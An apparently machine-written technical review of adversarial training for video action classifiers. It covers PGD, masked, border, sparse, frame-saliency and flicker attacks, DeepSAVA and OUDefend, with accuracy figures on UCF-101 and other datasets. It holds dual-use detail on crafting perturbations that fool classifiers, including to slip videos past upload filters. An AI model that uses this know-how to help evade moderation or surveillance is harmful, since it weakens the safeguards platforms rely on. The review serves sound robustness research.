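# Adversarial training for video classifiers: how it is done, what robustness it gives and where that robustness stops

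## Video classifiers, adversarial attacks and the idea of adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. At each step of training, a program computes small changes to the inputs that push the model towards wrong answers, and the model then learns from the changed inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method on still images, where it is now the most widely studied family of defences. They have studied it much less on video, although some people have a motive to fool video classifiers. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attacker who wants to get a clip past content moderation, or to change the action that a surveillance system reports.

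A video classifier takes a short clip and returns one label, usually the name of a human action such as "bowling" or "playing violin". The clip consists of T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, with C colour values per pixel (three, for red, green and blue). The classifier is a function F_θ, with learned weights θ, that maps a clip X to one of K labels. A whole video is usually longer than a clip, so the software samples one or more clips from it and combines the results into a single label.

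### Models and datasets

One common video classifier design uses a network built for images to turn each frame into a list of features. An LSTM (long short-term memory, a layer that carries a running state from frame to frame) then processes the lists in order. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, trained such a model on 25 frames at a time, spread over five seconds of video.

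A 3D convolutional network slides small filters over height, width and time together, so even its early layers can respond to motion. C3D, an early example, takes 16 frames of 112×112 pixels. Carreira and Zisserman built I3D by stretching the filters of an image network along the time axis, and trained it on 64 frames of 224×224 pixels.

Video transformers cut each frame into patches and use attention, which compares the patches with one another and weights them accordingly. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which normally takes 8 frames of 224×224 pixels and cuts them into 1,568 patches. It compares each patch with those at the same position in the other frames, then with the other patches in its own frame.

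Research in this field often uses three datasets of human actions. The sizes below come from *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017).

| Dataset | Action classes | Clips | Videos the clips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 51 | 6,766 | 3,312 |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 13,320 | 2,500 |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 | 306,245 |

The last column matters because several clips can come from the same video. UCF-101, for example, contains seven clips from one video of the same person brushing their hair. Kay and colleagues already thought in 2017 that the two older datasets were nearing the end of their usefulness, but studies of adversarial training still use them. Kinfu and Vidal (2022) used UCF-101, with 9,537 training clips and 3,783 test clips, in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025)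 used UCF-101 and HMDB-51 in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*. According to *UCF101* by Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), a UCF-101 clip lasts 7.21 seconds on average at 25 frames per second, which is about 180 frames. A classifier typically takes in only a sample of these at a time.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial perturbation δ is a block of numbers with the same shape as the clip X. The attacker adds it to the clip so that the classifier mislabels X + δ, although a person watching would notice little or no difference.

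To make "little difference" exact, researchers fix a set of allowed perturbations, the ε-ball, which contains every δ whose size is at most ε. Researchers in this area mostly measure size by the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value in the clip. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an attack budget ε of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in every frame by up to 8. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. Masked and sparse attacks, which change only one region or a few frames, need a different rule.

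Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each input value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, and either queries the model many times and observes its outputs or prepares the attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. White-box tests are the natural choice for measuring a defence because their results don't depend on the weights staying secret.

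Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test videos that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and it can be interpreted only if the attack and its budget are also given. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of originally correctly classified videos that the model misclassifies after the attack. If an attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 20%, its success rate is 75%.

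Undefended video classifiers have very low accuracy under attack. Kinfu and Vidal's model fell from 92.3% on clean UCF-101 videos to around 2%. Plinskiy and colleagues tested a range of current classifiers on Kinetics-400 with a budget of 8/255, and average robust accuracy under a standard iterative attack was 5.2%. They used only 100 videos, so that figure is imprecise, but the imprecision doesn't affect the conclusion. They also warn that clip length, frame sampling and how clip scores are combined into a video label can all change the measured robustness, so two papers that both report "robust accuracy at 8/255" may not be comparable. Accuracy under one attack also doesn't measure how the model does against several at once (union accuracy), and it can overstate robustness if the model's gradients misdirect the attack (gradient masking).

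### Computing the attack: FGSM and PGD

Ordinary training uses a loss L, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label y a lower probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and uses it to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker instead computes the gradient with respect to the input and uses it to change the input so that the loss rises.

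Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(F_\theta(X), y)\big)$$

The attack moves every input value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It uses only the sign of the gradient and ignores its size.

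Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes work by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by as much as εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of input values, and a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 of them. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

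Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with several small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(F_\theta(X+\delta_i), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one. (The name says descent although the attack climbs; it is descent on the negative of the loss.) Take ε = 8 and α = 2, in units of 1/255, and four colour values partway through an attack:

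| Original value | δ before the step | Sign of the gradient | δ after the step | δ after projection | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +7 | + | +9 | +8 | 128 |
| 64 | −3 | − | −5 | −5 | 59 |
| 200 | +2 | − | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | −2 | − | −4 | −3 | 0 |

In the first row, the change exceeds the budget, so the projection reduces it from +9 to +8. The second change is within the budget, and the projection leaves it as it is. In the third row, the gradient has changed sign since an earlier step, so the attack reverses direction, which a one-step method cannot do. The fourth change, −4, is within the budget but would give an invalid colour value of −1, so the attack also has to clip the result to the valid range.

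### Training against the attack

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in deep networks, had already tried training on them, but their method of computing each example was too slow for much experimenting. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one extra gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on a loss that was half clean and half adversarial, recomputing the adversarial examples as the model changed. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the network's error rate on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86% to 90% of the FGSM examples wrong, so the benefit came from the direction of the changes.

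The form that most later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss on each example. The outer minimization is training, which searches for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. The formula is the same for video except for the shape of X.

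In each training iteration, the program draws a batch of labelled clips and gives each clip a random starting perturbation within the budget. It holds the weights fixed while it runs PGD for a set number of steps. It then feeds the altered clips to the model, computes the loss against the original labels, and updates the weights once, as in ordinary training. It discards the perturbations afterwards, so when a clip comes up again, the attack starts over against the updated weights.

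If a model reached near-zero loss in the min-max problem, no attack inside the budget could fool it. That guarantee depends on solving the inner problem exactly, and PGD only approximates the solution. To test PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The outer problem also lacks a full guarantee. Danskin's theorem, which justifies updating the weights at the worst-case input, assumes a smoothness that these networks lack, though the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs. All of this evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (32×32 photographs in ten classes), whose images are much smaller than a video clip.

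On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. The resulting network had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step attack and fell to 45.8% against a twenty-step one. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no resistance to PGD, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

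Image models have improved considerably since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, the best model has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at half the budget, 4/255. According to Bunzel, the clean accuracy of these two models is 5.9 and 12.2 points below that of the best undefended classifiers. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may now be possible.

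### What changes with video

A video clip has many more input values to attack than an image. TimeSformer's 8 frames contain about 1.2 million values, and I3D's 64 frames contain about 9.6 million, 64 times as many as one image of the same size. By the linear argument, this should help a white-box attacker, who can slightly change all of them at once. But the argument is only a rough guide, because a network with more inputs may well give each one less weight, so it does not show that videos are easier to fool than images.

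The extra values in a video make a black-box attack harder, because the attacker has to find out by querying the model what the gradient would otherwise show. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) puts the number of queries at roughly a hundred times that for images. Later attacks need fewer queries. For example, the one in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) searches only key frames and key regions.

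That saving is possible because video is redundant. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and on some datasets one frame is almost enough to determine the label. When Bertasius and colleagues removed all attention between frames from TimeSformer, its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.9% on Kinetics-400, but from 59.5% to 36.6% on Something-Something-V2, where the label depends much more on movement. Because of this redundancy, an attacker can either spread a faint change over every frame or concentrate the change on a few frames, a choice that a single image does not offer.

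Adversarial training on video also takes a lot of computation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to multi-step attacks and the higher dimension of the data. With seven PGD steps, each weight update needs seven extra forward and backward passes through the network, so adversarial training takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training. The increase is a bigger problem for video than for images because each pass already takes more computation. One run through the UCF-101 training set requires some 76,000 clip passes, compared with 9,537 in ordinary training. In Plinskiy and colleagues' tests on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, the average time per attacked video ranged from 2.26 seconds for TimeSformer to 35.74 seconds for ONE-PEACE, a multimodal model. Those attacks often ran for more than seven steps, but even at half of TimeSformer's time, attacking every UCF-101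 training clip one after another would take about three hours in every epoch.

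## Choosing the attacks to train on

Adversarial training makes a model resistant mainly to the kinds of perturbation that it meets during training, so the choice of attack matters a great deal. On screen the published attacks on video look nothing like one another: faint noise, a sticker, a coloured border, a flicker in the lighting. Yet most of them are the projected gradient descent (PGD) described above, restricted to some of the pixels. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, wrote their border attack in essentially this form:

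$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_i + \alpha \cdot m \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(F_\theta(X+\delta_i), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here m is a mask, an array of the same shape as the clip, with a 1 for every value the attack may change and a 0 for every value it must leave alone. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If m is 1 everywhere, the formula is ordinary PGD and the attack is dense. The same program produces different attacks when the 1s are limited to a rectangle, the border, scattered pixels or a few frames.

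Limiting an attack to a mask doesn't save computation, because finding the gradient at even 100 pixels means running the whole clip forwards through the network and then working backwards from the loss. Small masks usually come with a much larger budget ε, often the full 255, because an attacker who covers part of the picture isn't trying to keep the change faint.

Dense PGD may not be enough because border attacks can have a larger budget. A model that withstood every dense perturbation with ε = 8/255 would also withstand every border perturbation with ε = 8/255, since the dense set includes them, but that set does not include borders that can take any colour.

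### Four masks on the same clip

Lo and Patel resized their videos to 112×112 pixels, took 40 frames from each, and ran every attack for five iterations. A frame of that size has 12,544 pixels. Their four settings compare as follows, with colour values on the 0–255 scale:

| Attack | Pixels changed in each frame | Share of the frame | Largest change to a value | Pixels × largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
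| Dense PGD | all 12,544 | 100% | 4 | 50,176 |
| Rectangular occlusion | 30 × 30 = 900 | 7.2% | 255 | 229,500 |
| Adversarial framing (10-pixel border) | 112² − 92² = 4,080 | 32.5% | 255 | 1,040,400 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 100 | 0.8% | 255 | 25,500 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the total change per colour channel. The real limit is lower for the three full-range attacks, since a value of 120, for example, can change by at most 135. If the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues held exactly and every pixel had the same weight, an attack's effect would be proportional to this total. Compared with dense PGD, the salt-and-pepper attack would have about half the effect and the border attack about 21 times the effect.

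All four attacks break an undefended model. Lo and Patel's 3D convolutional network classified 89.0% of clean UCF-101 videos correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8.4% under the salt-and-pepper attack, 3.3% under dense PGD, 1.6% with the border and 0.5% with the rectangle. The rectangle lowered accuracy slightly more than a border with 4.5 times its area, perhaps because it can land on the person performing the action. But a difference of about one percentage point this close to zero is weak evidence that the rectangle is the stronger attack.

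The unequal areas make it hard to tell whether position or size caused a result. A border two pixels wide would cover 880 pixels, almost as many as the 30×30 rectangle. Kinfu and Vidal avoided the problem by sizing both attacks with a single ratio r, the share of the frame that the attack may change. Their masked PGD attack uses a patch whose height and width are √r times those of the frame, and they calculate the border's thickness from the same r.

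### Rectangles, and where to put them

The rectangle comes from Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They tested image models trained on dense PGD against two attacks that a person could carry out with printed objects: patterned eyeglass frames, which fool face recognition, and stickers on stop signs. The models did poorly against both but much better against the dense attacks they had trained on. Wu and colleagues concluded that the training had worked but had targeted the wrong threat. Because eyeglass frames and stickers both cover part of the picture, the researchers chose the simplest covering shape, a rectangle of fixed size, and let the attacker decide where it goes and what it contains.

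Choosing where to place the rectangle takes the most computation. A 30×30 rectangle has 83 × 83 = 6,889 possible positions in a 112×112 frame. Trying only every tenth pixel in each direction cuts that to 81, but searching 40 frames one after another would still take 3,240 forward passes per clip, in addition to the five PGD steps inside the rectangle.

Lo and Patel skipped the search and gave the rectangle a random position in each frame. This makes the computation manageable, and the 0.5% accuracy above shows that the attack can still break an undefended model. But a model trained on random positions may remain weak at the worst ones. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), a study of still images, argues that random placement rarely produces especially damaging positions, and that a model trained on one fixed position will probably do badly at others.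 As a compromise, it proposes starting from a random position and moving the patch step by step, trying either all four directions at each step or, to save computation, one chosen at random.

Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, learned a probability distribution over damaging patch positions instead of searching for them. They found that these distributions are similar across image models, so an attacker can learn one on a substitute model and use it against a different model. They also used such distributions for adversarial training.

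*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) reports contrary evidence, also from images. Patches optimised and applied at random positions were nearly as effective as patches at the most salient position, where the image has most influence on the output. The two results need not conflict, because saliency only gives a rough indication of where a patch will do most damage, whereas the location-optimised attack adjusts the position to the patch itself.

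Lo and Patel's rectangle jumps to a new place in every frame. Random placement covers the middle of the picture most often, but still in only about 13% of frames (900 of the 6,889 positions). A classifier that combines evidence over time can therefore find in other frames whatever the rectangle hides in one. A real sticker would stay on its object for the whole clip, so training on jumping rectangles may not prepare a classifier well for it.

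### Borders and scattered pixels

Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, considered an uploader who wants to get forbidden videos past a website's filter without spoiling the picture. Their attack adds a thin border around each frame and leaves the original content untouched. The attack is universal, meaning that the same border is used for every video. They made the border by placing it around a batch of clips, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to it, adjusting it to raise the loss, and repeating this with the next batch.

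They attacked a 3D convolutional network that took 16 frames of 112×112 pixels from UCF-101 and had 85.95% accuracy:

| Border width | Accuracy with a random-noise border | Accuracy with the adversarial border |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 82.57% | 65.77% |
| 2 pixels | 80.53% | 22.12% |
| 3 pixels | 81.11% | 9.45% |
| 4 pixels | 79.74% | 2.05% |

Applying the border takes almost no computation, but Żołna and colleagues needed 60 passes through the training set to make it. That is too many for adversarial training, which has to recompute the attack as the model's weights change. Lo and Patel computed a separate border for each clip in five steps, over the outer 10 pixels of the existing picture. Unlike random placement of the rectangle, this shortcut strengthens the attack, because each border has to fool the model on only one clip.

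Lo and Patel created the salt-and-pepper attack, basing it on an image attack that changes a single pixel. The image attack finds that pixel by differential evolution, which repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps the better ones. To save computation, Lo and Patel instead picked 100 pixels at random in each frame and ran PGD on those.

An attack can choose its pixels more carefully, but this takes more computation. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation*, Du, Liu and Yan (2022) grouped similar neighbouring pixels into "superpixels". They ranked frames, superpixels and pixels by how much a change would raise the score of the intended wrong label and lower the scores of the others, then changed only the highest-ranked ones. Their attack altered less than 1% of the pixels, roughly the same share as Lo and Patel's, but put the changes where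 the model is most sensitive. The ranking requires derivatives for the scores of all the classes, of which UCF-101 has 101, while PGD needs the gradient of only one loss at each step.

### Attacks on a few frames

A mask can also switch off whole frames. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, chose frames by their saliency, the average size of the gradient over the frame's pixels:

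$$S_n = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\big|\nabla_{x_n} L(F_\theta(X), y)[h][w]\big|$$

Here x_n is frame n. A high value means that small changes to the frame can change the loss a lot. The iterative version of the attack changes the most salient frame by the full budget, in the direction of the gradient's sign, and checks the predicted label. If the prediction is still correct, the attack moves to the next most salient frame, and continues until the label changes or no frames are left. It can use the original gradient throughout, or recompute the gradient and the ranking after every failed attempt. Inkawhich and colleagues compared both versions with a "one-shot" attack, which is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applied to every frame, although it appears in later work under the name of frame saliency.

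Their classifier took 11 frames at a time, estimated the motion between them and classified the motion. Without an attack it had 74.0% accuracy. With a budget of 0.005, about 1.3/255 if colour values run from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | Average frames changed when the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 25.7% | 11 |
| Iterative, original gradient | 25.3% | 2.4 |
| Iterative, recomputed gradient | 3.8% | 2.9 |

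Changing two or three frames did as much damage as changing all 11 with the same gradient, which shows that much of a dense one-step attack is redundant. Recomputing the gradient mattered far more than the number of frames changed.

The iterative versions are awkward to use in a training loop. Some clips need one changed frame and others need many, so a batch takes as long as its slowest clip. The attack also stops as soon as the label changes, so the resulting clip lies just past the decision boundary, whereas the min-max problem requires the perturbation with the highest loss.

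Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, let the optimisation itself find which frames to change, by minimizing

$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2 \;-\; L(F_\theta(X+\delta), y)$$

The sum is the ℓ2,1 norm, which adds up the Euclidean length of the perturbation in each frame, and λ sets its weight against the loss. Suppose one perturbation has length 1 in each of four frames and another has length 2 in a single frame. Both have an overall Euclidean length of 2, but their ℓ2,1 norms are 4 and 2. The penalty therefore favours perturbations confined to few frames.

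Wei and colleagues also used a mask over time to fix the number of changed frames. On 40-frame UCF-101 videos, changing the first eight frames fooled the model every time, changing four fooled it 91.8% of the time, and changing one fooled it 59.7% of the time. The perturbations were stronger when fewer frames were changed, with the reported mean change rising from 0.07 for all 40 frames to 1.93 for one.

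These figures come from models that end in a recurrent layer such as an LSTM, which carries the effect of an early change into later frames. Attacks transferred less well to a model that averages over frames, so changing a single frame may not succeed against other designs.

The attack saves time by shortening the video. Each iteration took 2.85 seconds when computed on all 40 frames and 0.095 seconds on one frame. With a recurrent model, an attacker can compute the perturbation on the first few frames and then put those frames back into the full video. In adversarial training, the model would still have to process the whole clip for the weight update.

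### Flickering

The flickering attack adds one colour offset to every pixel of a frame, so the frame keeps its content and looks slightly tinted or differently lit. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, needed only three numbers per frame, one each for red, green and blue. Their I3D model took 90 frames of 224×224 pixels, so the attack had 270 numbers to choose where dense PGD would have had 13.5 million. They minimized

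$$\ell\big(F_\theta(X+\delta), y\big) + \lambda\big(\beta_1 D_1(\delta) + \beta_2 D_2(\delta)\big)$$

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2, \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial t}\right\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2\delta}{\partial t^2}\right\rVert_2^2$$

The loss ℓ falls to zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the right label's by a chosen margin. D₁ penalizes "thickness", the size of the offsets. D₂ penalizes "roughness", measured by the differences between the offsets of neighbouring frames and the changes in those differences. For one colour channel over four frames that repeat in a loop, the offsets +3, +3, −3, −3 and +3, −3, +3, −3 have the same average size, 3, but the average change between frames is 3 in the first sequence and 6 in the second. A viewer would notice the second more easily. In one of Pony and colleagues'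 examples, the smoother flicker was less visible even though it was two and a half times as thick.

A separate flicker computed for each video fooled I3D every time, with an average thickness of only 1.0% of the colour range, or about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale. A single flicker used for all videos fooled it on 93.0% of them but needed a thickness of 15.5%, which is easy to see.

The published form of the attack is slow. In the example that Pony and colleagues traced, the label changed at iteration 40, and most of the iterations from there to 600 went into making the flicker less visible. Adversarial training doesn't need that second phase, because a hard budget can replace the penalties. For each frame and colour, the program would add up the gradient over all pixels, take the sign of the sum, move the offset by α and project it back into the budget. This is PGD in which the pixels of a frame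 share one offset per colour instead of being masked, and each step takes the same amount of compute.

Whether to train on flickering attacks depends on the size of their offsets. Dense PGD with a budget of 8/255 already allows any flicker with offsets up to 8, so in principle it covers many of the faint flickers made for single videos, although PGD may seldom produce anything like a flicker. The strong universal flickers are far outside that budget.

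### What to run in the training loop

The table below compares the work each attack adds for one 40-frame clip, before the weight update. The frame saliency counts are for the method extended from 11 frames to 40, and the flickering count comes from the single example above.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot frame saliency | 1 | 1 |
| Five-step PGD, dense or with a fixed or random mask | 5 | 5 |
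| Iterative frame saliency, original gradient | up to 41 | 1 |
| Iterative frame saliency, recomputed gradient | up to 41 | up to 40 |
| Flickering with penalties, run until it settles | about 600 | about 600 |
| Rectangle with a coarse position search in every frame | 3,245 | 5 |

Dense PGD is the natural starting point. It models an attacker who can edit the video file, and it perturbs every pixel of every frame, so training covers the whole input. Newer attacks are also not much stronger. In Plinskiy and colleagues' benchmark, undefended models had 5.2% accuracy under a standard iterative attack of this kind and 3.8% under the strongest of six other attacks.

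Masked attacks are worth training on when they match the expected threat. Someone who expects stickers or objects in front of the camera has reason to train on rectangles, and a platform that screens uploads has reason to train on borders, which leave the video watchable. Both take the same compute as dense PGD if the program skips the position search. Their drawback is limited coverage, since a border always falls in the same place and doesn't prepare the model for perturbations in the middle of the picture. The salt-and-pepper attack covers all regions over many clips, but it doesn't correspond to any obvious real attacker and is probably more useful as a test.

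Lo and Patel sorted their attacks into two groups: dense PGD and salt-and-pepper, and the rectangle and border. They trained on PGD and the rectangle and held out the other two. In their experiments, protection against the salt-and-pepper attack came mainly from training on dense PGD, even though its mask makes it look closer to the rectangle, since both change few pixels by a lot.

Kinfu and Vidal instead trained on one-shot frame saliency, iterative frame saliency, masked PGD and the frame border, and held out flickering. They criticized Lo and Patel's experiments as limited to weak attacks, but their own held-out attack was not especially strong. Averaged over three settings on 100 videos, their undefended model had 42.3% accuracy under flickering and 7.0% or less under each of the four attacks used in training.

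Many newer attacks, especially black-box ones, are too slow to run between weight updates. Plinskiy and colleagues allow black-box attacks 200 iterations, ten times as many as white-box attacks. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to pick frames and another to pick regions within them. Against three common classifiers, their attack averaged between 238 and 8,710 queries per video, depending on the classifier, the dataset and the type of distortion, while some earlier attacks needed more than 10,000. *TenAd* (2025) attributes much of the computation in such attacks to finding the best frames to change. Even at 238 queries, the attack makes about 24 times as many passes through the model as five-step PGD, and its two networks would have to keep adapting to a classifier that changes after every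 batch. Physical attacks are also hard to fit into training. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) describes a texture that has to work across many clips and camera movements, so a program cannot simply compute a new one for each training clip.

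## Choosing which parts of the model to train

A video classifier usually consists of a backbone, which turns the clip into a list of features, and a smaller head, which turns the features into a label. Developers often download a backbone already trained on a large dataset, freeze its weights and train only the head. This works well for ordinary classification but badly for adversarial training, because the training can't correct the frozen weights in the backbone.

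Write the classifier as

$$F(X) = h_\psi\big(g_\varphi(X)\big)$$

where g is the backbone with weights φ and h is the head with weights ψ. The attacker's gradient runs from the loss through the head and the backbone to the pixels, so the attack can exploit weaknesses in both. If φ stays fixed, training can repair only ψ.

Suppose one feature has the value +1 for bowling clips and −1 for violin clips. If an attack within the budget can shift it by 0.5, a head that puts the boundary at 0 still classifies every clip correctly. If the attack can shift it by 3, a bowling clip can end up at −2 and a violin clip at +2, and no head can separate the two classes by this feature. Only a change to the backbone can make the shift smaller.

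Freezing the backbone saves less computation in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where the program can run the backbone once per clip and store the features. The attack changes the pixels at every step, so the program has to run the backbone again each time.

### DeepSAVA: an attack on one frame

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, developed an attack called DeepSAVA that can fool a classifier by changing one frame of a 40-frame clip. It moves the pixels of that frame slightly, as a shaking camera might, and adds noise. The attack minimizes

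$$\lambda\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\hat X, X)\big) - \ell_{adv}(\hat X, y), \qquad \hat X = S(U, X, M) + M\cdot N$$

Here M is a mask that selects the frame, U is a field of small displacements, S is the function that applies them, and N is the noise. The loss ℓ_adv grows as the classifier's prediction moves away from the correct label y. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods and equals 1 for identical pictures. Mu and colleagues chose it because a slight rotation changes many pixel values, and therefore the usual norms, even though the picture looks much the same to a person.

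Gradient descent can find U and N but not M, since a frame is either selected or not. DeepSAVA therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. It tries a frame, runs gradient descent on that frame and records the final loss. It then uses the results so far to estimate which frame offers the largest expected improvement, and tries that one next. On 100 videos, this gave the same fooling rates as trying all the frames and took 16.1 seconds per video instead of 70.4.

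The table shows the share of UCF-101 videos that the attack fooled by changing one frame:

| Classifier | Noise, first frame | Displacement, first frame | Both, first frame | Both, selected frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 52.8% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 57.2% |
| Inception-v3 (image network) | 42.5% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| I3D | 10.1% | 30.0% | 47.6% | 99.9% |

Choosing the frame doubled the fooling rate on I3D but made little difference for the CNN-LSTM, where the search mostly picked early frames anyway. Mu and colleagues report an overall fooling rate of 99.5% to 100% for I3D, although it was the most accurate of the three classifiers on clean videos. They suggest that I3D depends heavily on the structure of the whole clip. Its 3D filters can also spread the damage from one frame to features at many points in time.

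Mu and colleagues measured these rates with a limit of 100 iterations but no limit on the size of the change. When they required a minimum structural similarity, the fooling rate on I3D was 96.2% at a minimum of 0.96 and 35.4% at 0.98.

### How DeepSAVA's training recipes divide the model

The code repository for the *DeepSAVA* attack (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) has different training instructions for the two video designs, CNN-LSTM and I3D. For the CNN-LSTM, the user first trains Inception-v3 adversarially, then uses it to extract features from the videos and trains the LSTM on those features. I3D has its own training script, which builds on models already trained on Kinetics.

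In the CNN-LSTM method, the adversarial loss trains only the image network. The LSTM learns from stored features, so the program cannot recompute pixel attacks against it as its weights change. The LSTM benefits from the image network's more stable features, but it doesn't learn to resist a perturbation whose effect builds up from frame to frame. I3D is a single network, so one adversarial loss can train every layer, including those that respond to motion.

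At 16 seconds per clip, running the full DeepSAVA search during training would take more than 40 hours for one pass through the UCF-101 training set. *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)* (Mu, 2023) describes a faster procedure based on PGD. Each attack step applies a displacement and noise to the selected frames, then moves the pixel values by 1/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign. The displacement and noise start out random, and the published pseudocode never optimizes them. It also takes the frame mask as an input instead of finding it by Bayesian search. The model therefore trains against a much weaker attack than the full DeepSAVA search, which fooled I3D almost every time.

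*Enhancing robustness in video recognition models* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) reports in its abstract, without figures, that this training produces more robust classifiers than PGD adversarial training. According to Mu, the advantage holds against DeepSAVA, the attack that inspired the training method, and against the sparse attack of Wei, Zhu and Su. Both attacks concentrate their changes on a few frames, so an advantage against them does not imply one against dense PGD.

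### OUDefend: new layers inside the network

Adversarial training needs a model with enough capacity, so another option is to add trainable layers to the backbone. In *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020) designed a block called OUDefend, meant to restore features disturbed by an attack. They put one block after the fourth convolutional stage of a 3D ResNet-18 and trained the whole network on adversarial videos. Their 2021 conference slides instead show an OUDefend block after each residual block.

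The block has two branches. One shrinks the feature maps and then enlarges them, so that each filter covers a large part of the frame and collects global information. The other enlarges the maps and then shrinks them, so that each filter covers a small area and preserves local detail. The block merges the two results and adds them to the original features. It has 0.6 million parameters, compared with 33.0 million in the rest of the network.

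Lo and colleagues compared it with plain adversarial training and with four denoising blocks adapted to video from Xie and colleagues' designs for image networks. The figures are accuracies on UCF-101 under attack. The average covers six attacks, two of which are not in the table: PGD with a Euclidean budget and an attack that multiplies pixel values.

| Network | Dense PGD | Rectangle | Border | Salt-and-pepper | Average of six attacks |
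|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 33.9% | 41.3% | 74.8% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| With denoising blocks | 31.5% | 37.6% | 58.9% | 49.1% | 42.2% |
| With OUDefend | 34.2% | 42.0% | 81.8% | 56.3% | 49.5% |

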